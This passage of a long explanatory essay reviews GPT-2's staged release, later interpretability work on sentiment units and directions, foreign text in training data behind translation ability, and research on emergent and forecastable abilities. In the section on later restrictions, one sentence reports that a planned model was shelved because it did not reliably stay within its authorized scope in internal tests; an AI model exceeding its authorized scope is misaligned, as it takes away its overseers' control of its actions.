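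This evidence is fairly good for amateurs, who tend to organize in public. It shows little about governments and skilled criminal groups, which have the means to use a model like GPT-2 and do not discuss their plans on open forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring also cannot show that withholding the models prevented any misuse. Would-be spammers may have been waiting for a better model, or may never have needed one. Getting GPT-2 to write usable messages consistently without close supervision was still difficult, which may have protected people more than the release schedule did.

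### Later views of the decision

Irene Solaiman, who was first author on OpenAI's report, discussed staged release again in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She wrote that the GPT-2 case had caused debate but that some people still recommended the method. Staged release depends on the developer keeping control of the unreleased version. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service, planning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

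Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, returned to the subject in a 2024 essay. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that well-informed forecasts of AI risks will come true at some point, but that people have "a poor record" of saying when, on what scale and how badly. He considered this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policies now. GPT-2 is a good example, since OpenAI named plausible abuses but found almost no sign of them over the next nine months.

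In the same essay, Clark warned that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, and he had come to disagree with proposals such as requiring a licence to develop AI systems. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor AI's effects and measure how its capabilities develop. He had also kept making the argument about unknown abilities. In March 2023, in a passage that Willison also quotes, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the newly released GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew all the ways people might misuse it.

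OpenAI's later restrictions followed more specific tests than in 2019, when it held back whole models before measuring how readily people would believe or misuse their text. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in that area. Later that month, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This problem differed in kind from those on OpenAI's 2019 list, which included only harms that people might commit with GPT-2.

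## What later studies found inside the models and in the data

OpenAI had released the weights of the 2017 review model, and by the end of 2019 anyone could download every GPT-2 model and a close copy of WebText. Other researchers could then check two claims that OpenAI's papers had left uncertain: that one unit held nearly all of the review model's information about sentiment, and that GPT-2 had learned translation from stray examples in its training text.

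### The classifier without the sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues had shown that the sentiment unit alone classified film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units, but they had not tried removing it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tried this with OpenAI's weights in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They ran the model over four sets of reviews and trained three classifiers on each set: one on all the units, one on every unit except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone.

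| Test | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| MR | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| CR | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and slightly raised it on the Stanford Treebank. The unit alone was about three points less accurate than all the units together on the three sets of single sentences, but only 0.8 points less accurate on IMDB. The 2017 claim about the unit was based on IMDB, the most favourable of the four tests.

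Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford Treebank. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all of them did not use it. In another test, they deleted units one by one, starting with those with the highest weights in the full classifier. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment unit only when about 100 units were left.

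The model therefore held a lot of information about sentiment outside the unit, and Radford and colleagues were wrong to conclude that the unit represented almost all of it. Their narrower finding, that the unit alone classifies long film reviews about as well as the whole state, still holds. The unit also reduced the need for labelled data, a practical advantage this comparison leaves out. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their classifiers on 70% of each labelled dataset, which is plenty for fitting 100 weights, whereas the 2017 classifier got good results from as few as 11 labelled sentences.

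The results for the random sets would be more informative if compared with the same test on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio had found that even layers with random weights can pass on useful information, and some of the accuracy of 100 random units may come from traces of individual words like "awful" that any network would retain for a while.

Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the review model from scratch. Their version had a strongly predictive unit too, as did an earlier one by NVIDIA, but in both the sign was reversed, so high values went with negative reviews. These versions strengthen the evidence from OpenAI's own second model that the unit did not arise by chance. They have the same limits as that model, though, because they had much the same design and also learned from Amazon reviews.

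### How a unit can be sufficient but not necessary

A unit is sufficient for a task if a classifier can do the task with that unit alone, and necessary if the classifier fails without it. The sentiment unit was nearly sufficient but not necessary. This can happen when other parts of the network also hold the same information, even if each part holds very little of it.

Suppose that a review's sentiment s is either 1 or −1, and that each of 100 units has the value s plus random noise with a standard deviation of 8. Guessing from the sign of one such unit is right about 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Averaging all 100 units leaves s unchanged but shrinks the noise to

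8 / √100 = 0.8

and a guess from the average is right about 89% of the time. That is close to what the sentiment unit achieved alone on the Stanford Treebank. The example assumes that the noise in different units is unrelated. Real units probably share many of their errors, so adding thousands more helps much less than this calculation would suggest.

The design of the review model makes such copies likely. It computes each new cell value from the whole previous state, so the sentiment unit's value can affect every other unit at the next character. Some of the information in the other 4,095 units may have come from the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs after the network had read the text with the unit in place, so their experiment shows only that a classifier can do without it. OpenAI's generated reviews show that the network uses the unit,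 but not whether the network depends on it. To test that, someone would have to disable the unit while the network reads.

This also means that deleting the unit that best represents a dangerous concept may not remove the concept from a network. If the concept is as widely duplicated as sentiment was, the rest of the network could still use it.

### One word at the end of a review

The 2017 paper described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment and suggested that the model's final state mostly reflected the last few sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test text. On the Stanford Treebank, adding "Wonderful" lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to guessing, and adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%.

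A single added word had little effect on accuracy for the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long. Ten added words reduced accuracy to 50.30% for praise and 53.17% for criticism. The classifier in these tests used the whole final state, so the weakness affected much more than the sentiment unit.

Averaging the state over the whole text, instead of taking only its final values, solved most of the problem. On the Stanford Treebank this version scored 88.03% on the original sentences and about 89% with either word added. Without the added words it did worse than the final state on the three sets of short texts, but slightly better on IMDB. The state had evidently reflected the sentiment of the earlier text as the network processed it, but much of this was no longer easy to recover at the end. Both versions also missed opinions expressed less obviously, such as in a sentence about throwing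 Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas "into a blender".

### Sentiment as a direction in Transformers

GPT-2 and its successors are Transformers, so they need not represent sentiment the way the review model did. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a representation of sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. They extended the work to more models in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024).

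Tigges and colleagues searched for a direction, which is a list of weights like those of a linear classifier. The weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state gives the text's position on a scale from hostile to favourable. A single unit is a special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The directions they found were spread over many numbers.

Finding such a direction took very little data. The researchers put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a sentence about a film, used a program to sort the model's internal states into two clusters without labels, and took the line between the clusters' centres as the direction. Methods that used labels gave similar directions. The direction also worked on ordinary web text and, in one of the Pythia models, on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

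In the smallest GPT-2, a word's position along the sentiment direction depended on context as well as on the word itself. In "You never fail", the word "fail" is on the negative side in the first layers and on the positive side a few layers later. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 phrases with negations, and the value switched sides in 96% of them. This is direct evidence about a 2019 model, though only the smallest of the four GPT-2 models.

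The main removal test used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave it sentences from the Stanford Treebank, followed by "Review Sentiment:", and kept only those it classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They then replaced the model's position along the sentiment direction with an average value, for every token in every layer. Accuracy fell to 62%; guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On whole IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%.

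The two tests differ, which may explain why the Transformer seems to depend on its sentiment direction far more than the review model depended on its unit. After deleting the unit, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier, which could learn to use whatever information was left. Tigges and colleagues intervened while the model was running, so it could not adapt. Their result shows that the Transformer uses the direction for this task, which the deletion test could not show about the review model's unit. A new classifier might still find sentiment elsewhere in the Transformer's state.

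### Storage at commas and full stops

Much of the effect came from commas, which have no sentiment of their own. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell from 100% to 82%, almost half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the model's entire state at the commas with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 for removing the sentiment direction alone. So nearly everything the commas contributed to this task was sentiment.

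The researchers examined this more closely with short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a story with the opposite attitude. Swapping only the phrases narrowed the model's preference for the right word over the wrong one by 38%, and swapping only the punctuation narrowed it by 37%. When they inserted irrelevant text after each opinion, the effect of the full stops relative to the phrases rose from 0.29 times with no extra text to 1.15 times with 22 extra word pieces.

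This resembles what Radford and colleagues saw in 2017, when the sentiment unit changed sharply at the ends of phrases and sentences. Both networks seem to settle their estimate once a clause is complete, which makes sense because a later word can reverse an earlier one. The evidence from 2017 was a few coloured examples, whereas Tigges and colleagues measured how much the stored value mattered. The 2017 review model has to carry its estimate forward through every character, while a Transformer can store it at a comma and retrieve it later.

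### Why one network used a unit and the other a direction

The difference in design may also explain why the review model had a single prominent unit. Each layer of a Transformer reads the internal state h by multiplying it by weights W. Suppose that a second network stores Rh instead, where R is a rotation that mixes all the numbers without losing information, and uses the weights WRᵀ. It computes exactly the same thing:

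WRᵀ × Rh = Wh

A feature represented by a single number in the first network is spread over many in the second, and both networks work equally well. Training therefore does little to favor single numbers, which is why Tigges and colleagues expected a direction spread over many numbers.

This does not work for the memory cells of an LSTM, because its gates act on each cell separately. The Transformer results therefore fit the 2017 guess that the gates favour single units, but they are not a clean test of it, because the Transformers also differed in training text and size. Researchers have now found a readable estimate of sentiment in both kinds of network, but prediction alone does not seem to require that a single neuron hold it.

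### Emotion and tone in recent models

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction could be split into more specific feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for separate directions for 171 emotion words in their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each word, averaged its internal state over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a direction, or "emotion vector", for each word.

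The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In a user's message about taking Tylenol, the researchers raised the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one and kept the other words the same. Some of the vectors changed as the number rose.

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to compute an Elo rating for each activity. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's state while it read about certain activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the first change would raise an even chance of being chosen to about 77%, and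 the second would lower it to about 15%.

These results extend the 2017 finding by showing representations that are far more detailed than a scale from bad to good and that affect choices as well as the tone of the writing. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute these representations to their usefulness for predicting what people write, much as OpenAI's researchers had explained the sentiment unit. But Sonnet 4.5 was further trained to act as an assistant, so these experiments cannot show how much prediction contributed on its own. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text and do not by themselves keep a running record of anyone's mood, though the 2017 unit was closer to such a record. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

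Sentiment looks less simple in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 221 events with a good and a bad outcome, each in eight styles, such as formal, casual or suitable for children. For each pair, they subtracted the studied model's state for the bad version from its state for the good one. They averaged these differences across all eight styles for most of the events to get one shared direction. On the remaining events, they averaged the differences separately for the four styles that varied the tone and the four that varied the intended reader. Both averages pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means the same direction.

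For individual pairs, however, the shared direction was only a modest part of the difference, and removing it left 83% to 91% of the difference's length. Some of the rest depended systematically on style, and the researchers used it to change the tone of Llama's writing. The adjusted text won 92.8% of blind comparisons on tone, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the intended sentiment.

That large remainder is compatible with the steep drop in accuracy that Tigges and colleagues measured. They tested how much one task relied on the direction, while Du and colleagues measured how much of the whole difference between good and bad versions of the same event lay along it. Those versions differ in many words and details that don't affect whether a reader would call the text favourable. The new results also come from texts that another language model wrote on request, which are tidier than customer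 reviews.

### Foreign text in "English" training data

The other dispute was about where GPT-2's ability to translate came from. Radford and colleagues had found 10 MB of French in WebText after trying to remove it. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022), Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language detector over each line of several supposedly English collections, including OpenWebText, Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of WebText.

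OpenWebText had about 6.4 billion English words and symbols and 18.6 million in other languages (less than 0.3% of the total), including 2.5 million in French. The whole collection takes up 38 GB, about 6 bytes per word or symbol, so the French text would take up about 15 MB, reasonably close to OpenAI's figure for WebText.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the lines the detector had marked as foreign. Of these, 175 contained only foreign text, four mixed it with English, two were translations, and one was an English line with a foreign name. The other 18 were mistakes. Translations were rare among the marked lines, but this method would miss many of the passages the GPT-2 paper prints, because an English sentence that quotes one French word and explains it would usually count as English.

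Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested whether this leftover foreign text matters, using BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three models trained on mostly English text. The main task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in more than 50 languages. RoBERTa, whose training text included OpenWebText, generally did better in languages it had seen more of. The rank correlation between the amount of text and accuracy was 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. Similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. These are correlations, and none of the tests involved translation or GPT-2, but the results make it more plausible that a small fraction of foreign text can have a noticeable effect. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubted that anyone could train a truly monolingual model at this scale, since even strong language detectors make enough mistakes to let millions of foreign words through.

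### Training without the accidental translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training text of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They found passages that contained both English and another language, then matched each non-English sentence with the English sentence closest in meaning. To do this, they used a program that represents sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers, whatever the language.

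Only 0.34% of the passages in PaLM's training text contained a translated sentence, but the text was so large that this came to more than 30 million sentence pairs in 44 languages. The pairs were good enough to train a conventional translation system. One trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

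In these passages, people on the web also often introduced a translation with the name of its language and a colon. Briakou and colleagues tried some of these labels as prompts. For translation out of English, replacing an English label such as "French:" with the language's own name, "Français:", raised PaLM's average score from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short sequences of characters. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. As with GPT-2 and "TL;DR:", a label that people already used for the task on the web brought out an ability that a different prompt had partly hidden.

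To see how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on samples of PaLM's text, removing more of the foreign-language material for each successive model. They replaced what they removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt.

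| Removed from the training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| passages with translated sentences | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| all passages mixing English and another language | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| all non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The passages with translated sentences made up 0.5% of the training text, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than a tenth. With five example translations in the prompt, which is closer to how OpenAI tested GPT-2, the smaller model's score fell by 5.9 points from 14.8, and the larger model's fell by 3.0 points from 30.4.

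GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was much closer in size to the smaller model. It had also seen far less foreign text, whereas purely foreign text made up about 14% of the training data for the full versions of these models. Both facts suggest that GPT-2 depended heavily on the accidental translations in WebText, as Radford and colleagues had supposed. This is an inference from other models trained on different text, but it supports those who said the web had supplied the examples, at least for a model of GPT-2's size.

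The 8-billion-parameter model's results are harder to explain that way. It may have connected the languages through shared words and texts on similar subjects, with little need for translated sentences. But the removal was also incomplete, because Briakou and colleagues could detect only whole translated sentences. Explanations of single words, like the one of *parfum* in WebText, would have stayed in the data until they removed all mixed passages, and even then their language detector missed some foreign text. The model that was meant to train on no foreign text could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, where a few leftover passages and familiar-looking words would help most.

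## In what sense the abilities were unplanned, and whether they could be foreseen

The French in GPT-2's training text was left over from a filter that OpenAI had meant to remove it. Yet the researchers tested GPT-2 on French anyway, because they thought it might have learned some. Translation was therefore unplanned in some senses of the word but not in others, and four senses are worth keeping apart:

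- An ability is **untrained** if nobody trained the model on examples made for the task.
- It is **unintended** if the developers were not trying to produce it.
- It is **unforeseen** if nobody predicted that the model would have it, or how good it would be.
- It is **undiscovered** if the model has it but nobody knows, because nobody has run a test that would reveal it.

Developers can aim for an ability without expecting to get it. They can also foresee one they don't want, as OpenAI did when it listed spam among the likely uses of GPT-2. The table applies the four senses to the main findings of 2017 and 2019.

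| Finding | Untrained? | Unintended? | Unforeseen? | Undiscovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in the 2017 model | yes, though the classifier needed labels | no, the researchers chose the data for it | partly, they hoped for it but were surprised | no, they had planned the test |
| Its concentration in one unit | yes | yes | yes | yes, until they inspected the classifier |
| GPT-2's summarization | yes | partly, they wanted tasks in general | partly, they expected some tasks but gave no scores | no, they had planned the test |
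| GPT-2's translation | yes | partly, they wanted tasks but removed foreign pages | yes, at the level it reached | no, they had planned the test |

### What the researchers wanted and what surprised them

Radford and colleagues set out to capture sentiment in 2017, so it is wrong to describe the model's knowledge of it as something they stumbled on. They wrote that they would "attempt to learn an unsupervised representation that accurately contains this concept", and they picked Amazon reviews because they wanted "high-quality sentiment representations". OpenAI also mentioned a "carefully-chosen dataset" in its post.

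The researchers were still surprised, according to the post, because the model had learned an interpretable feature and had arrived at sentiment merely by predicting characters. Their surprise doesn't contradict the paper, since researchers often try things they doubt will work. These researchers had some reason to hope, because earlier research had shown that recurrent networks trained to predict words learn useful word vectors.

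Nobody had planned for a single unit to track sentiment. The cells found in 2015 that tracked quotations and line position might have led someone to guess that a unit would track something in the reviews, but hardly that one unit would track sentiment so well. After the first result, such units were easier to predict, and three other models trained on Amazon reviews also had one.

In 2019 the aim was much broader. Radford and colleagues were interested in tasks of every kind and wanted "to avoid making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time". They then chose tasks that had standard tests and wrote a prompt for each. So they intended summarization only as one of many possible tasks, and they guessed that "TL;DR:" would get the model to write a summary.

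Translation is the oddest case. The researchers had given translation into French as an example of a task that a language model could in principle learn when they set out their theory. They were surprised only that GPT-2 could do it after seeing so little French, which is why even a score lower than that of word-by-word substitution impressed them.

### Abilities that nobody had looked for

A planned test can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of. Of the cases before GPT-2, the translated names in Google Brain's machine-written Wikipedia articles come closest to a real discovery, because the researchers noticed them only while reading the output.

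A more important example is GPT-3, which did better on hard problems if the prompt asked it to write out its reasoning first. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) reports that people discovered this ability only several months after GPT-3 had become widely available.

Bowman also writes that OpenAI apparently discovered only after training that GPT-3 could learn practical tasks from a few examples in its prompt. This is a weaker case of an undiscovered ability because OpenAI had already put examples into GPT-2's translation prompts, so it had good reason to try the same with GPT-3.

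In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) looked for an unwanted ability. They gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program made for this purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted a new crime about 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

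Ganguli and colleagues do not think anyone should use a language model for this, and they warn that the data contain errors and biases of their own. They wanted to show that a harmful skill can develop without anyone noticing. Accuracy rose with model size, so someone who had run the test on small models could probably have predicted the result for larger ones, though the hard part was thinking of the test. Jack Clark, who had argued in 2019 that people must probe a model to learn what it can do, co-wrote the paper.

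### OpenAI's forecast and GPT-3's translations

In 2019, OpenAI predicted that more computing power and data would improve GPT-2's task scores, because it regarded the tasks as "a subset of general language modeling". It did not estimate how large the improvement would be.

GPT-3 provided a test of this a year later. With 64 example translations in the prompt, the largest version, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 39.2 BLEU from French into English and 32.6 from English into French. GPT-2 had scored 11.5 and 5 on the same test sets. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 beat earlier systems trained without translated pairs by about 5 BLEU when translating into English. It also beat the best supervised score they could find for French into English, though they suspected that better systems existed. Like GPT-2, it was weaker from English into French.

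The forecast was right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had also changed the training text. About 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not tried to filter them out as it had for GPT-2. OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 on the new text, which makes it possible to partly separate the two changes. The version with 1.3 billion parameters was slightly smaller than GPT-2, yet in Brown and colleagues' table of results for every size, it scored 31.1 translating into English and 21.5 into French.

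About 20 of the 28 points gained in translation into English, and 16 or 17 of the 28 gained in translation into French, came without any increase in model size. Going from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, about seven doublings, added the other 8 points for English and 11 for French. The foreign text is the most likely reason for the large initial gain, although the training differed in other ways and OpenAI never reported how many examples it had given GPT-2.

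The pattern is nearly the opposite for general-knowledge questions, where most of the improvement came with size. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 gave the expected answer 4.1% of the time. With examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 9.7% and the largest version 29.9%. The new training text may also have helped, since it included Wikipedia, which OpenAI had kept out of WebText. Brown and colleagues note that these questions often ask for details found there.

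Extrapolating from the trend across GPT-2's four models would have been more reliable for question answering than for translation. All four were trained on the same text, so their scores could not show how more French text in the training data would affect translation.

The prompt mattered as well. The table gives GPT-3's scores from French into English with different numbers of examples.

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
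|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 3.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 20.6 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 15.1 | 30.5 | 34.9 |
| 13 billion | 21.8 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| 175 billion | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |

Brown and colleagues describe "a smooth trend of improvement" in all three settings. This fits the column with 64 examples, but not the one with none, where the score rises from 3.1 to 20.6 and then drops to 15.1. The 1.3-billion-parameter model could already translate French when the prompt included a single example, but a tester who gave it only an instruction would have concluded that it could not, and would then have seen the ability appear suddenly in the next larger model.

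### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

By 2022 researchers could forecast a language model's average prediction error very well. If developers increase a model's size, its training text and the computing power for training in the right proportions, the error falls along a power law,

error ≈ a × N^(−b)

where N is the size and a and b are constants fitted to smaller models. Each doubling of size then lowers the error by the same percentage. OpenAI used a trend of this kind to predict an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that, Bowman reports, together took about 0.1% of the resources that GPT-4 itself needed.

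Ganguli and colleagues contrast this with particular abilities, which can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. One of their examples is GPT-3's addition of three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the largest got 80%. Another is the performance of Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%.

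They compare the difference to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day. Sums make up a tiny part of all text, so a model can go from failing at them to succeeding without any visible effect on its average error. Branwen had worried about this before GPT-3, when he asked whether a lower error would bring any particular ability.

In their view, a company can calculate what a larger model will cost and be fairly sure it will be better in general, which makes the investment safer, but can't say in advance what the model will be able to do. Bowman calls this "buying a mystery box". He cites a collection of 202 language tasks. Overall, scores tended to improve with model size, but scores on individual tasks rose gradually, rose abruptly, stayed level, fell, or fluctuated.

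Even a perfect forecast of GPT-2's average error would not have shown that the model would score 55 on questions about a passage but barely beat randomly chosen sentences at summarizing the news.

### Sudden abilities and pass-or-fail scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. The definition concerns only how scores change with model size, so an ability can be emergent even if the developers wanted it. GPT-2's ability to answer general questions arguably qualifies as emergent, since the smallest of the four GPT-2 models did no better than a trivial method.

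Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the sudden jumps in ability might be a "mirage". As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the argument, the jumps appear when answers are scored only as right or wrong, while the probabilities that models give to the correct symbols rise smoothly.

Three-digit addition is a good example. The answer to 556 + 497 is 1053, and an exact-match test gives no credit unless all four digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Suppose there are five models of increasing size, and per-digit accuracy rises by exactly 20 percentage points from each model to the next.

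| Model | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 55% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 75% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 95% | 81.5% |

The per-digit scores in the middle column rise in a straight line. In the right-hand column, the first two models seem unable to add, and about 60% of the improvement comes in the last step. A researcher who saw only those two models' right-hand scores would have had little reason to expect the fifth model's score. With the per-digit scores, the same researcher could have come close by extending a line through the first few points.

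One can also run the calculation backwards on GPT-3's real scores. With examples in the prompt, the versions with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 0.75%, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% of the three-digit additions right. Taking fourth roots gives about 29%, 31%, 54% and 95% per digit. These figures rise much less abruptly than the original scores, but not smoothly. They hardly change up to 6.7 billion parameters, then rise by 23 points when the size doubles. The calculation is rough, since errors in neighbouring digits are related, many answers have only three digits, and GPT-3 can write several digits as one word piece. Still, it suggests that the scoring accounts for much of the jump, though perhaps not all of it.

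Later work supports the idea that some changes are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their prediction error instead of their size. Models with the same design, training text and error did equally well on a range of tasks, even if their sizes differed. On certain tasks the ability appeared only once the error fell below a threshold, whether the scoring was continuous or pass-or-fail. Lower error therefore seems to bring particular abilities, at least when the training text stays the same. But the results of models whose error was still above the threshold did not indicate where it was.

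*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a more theoretical reply. It describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This limits what the network can compute, however the task is scored. The task is artificial, and few useful abilities are likely to have such a clear requirement. The example also shows that a sudden ability can be predictable, because someone who knows the minimum number of layers knows where to expect the change.

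The two sides partly answer different questions. A person who needs a sum done can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so they care about the jump in completely correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is encouraging for someone trying to foresee that jump, because it means a finer score on small models may give warning, but only if the forecaster already has the task in mind.

### Forecasting abilities in 2025 and 2026

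People's informal forecasts had been too low. Bowman describes a competition from the summer of 2021 in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tests in each of the next four years. The scores after one year were well above what the forecasters had expected after three.

Recent research has tried to improve on this by looking inside models or by comparing many of them. Whether a model gains an ability can depend partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues from the same year that models of one size, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely. Larger models succeed more often. An average score of 30% could therefore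 mean that three training runs in ten learned the task and seven did not. The paper followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. It found that the ability appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns, or which earlier word pieces to consult, that the task needed.

The older GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers each give scores for one model of each size, so a jump in either set of scores may be due to chance in a single training run. This includes GPT-3's jump in addition at 13 billion parameters.

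If an ability depends on a known mechanism, the mechanism may give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied how small Transformers learn to continue a repeated pattern, so that after seeing "A B" they predict "B" when "A" comes up again. This first requires a component that looks back at the previous symbol. Howe trained 30 identical models from different starting weights and recorded when this component formed. The models formed it in almost the same order as they later acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training. A rule based on the model's prediction error ranked the runs just as well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

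Howe also tried to break the method with an invented language in which looking back one symbol was useful in itself. The simple warning sign appeared in all ten runs where the models could not acquire the ability. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. All of this, as Howe makes clear, concerns small models and abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and nobody had such an understanding of how GPT-2 translated French.

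For large models, forecasters mostly rely on scores and computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that, under controlled conditions, accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law in the computing power used for training. Models in actual use are harder to predict because their developers train them further after the initial stage of predicting text, which can bring out hidden abilities. As a result, models trained with similar computing power can score very differently. The paper therefore forecasts the score that only the best models reach at a given level of computing power, instead of the score of any one model.

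That is a more modest goal than predicting what the next model will do, and it fits the evidence better. It would also have fit translation in 2019, when models of the same size could score 11.5 or 31.1 depending on their training text, and 3.1 or 31.1 depending on their prompt. But all these methods start with an ability that someone has named and can score. OpenAI had a French translation test ready for GPT-2, but nobody had a test ready for step-by-step reasoning when GPT-3 came out, so there was no score to extrapolate.
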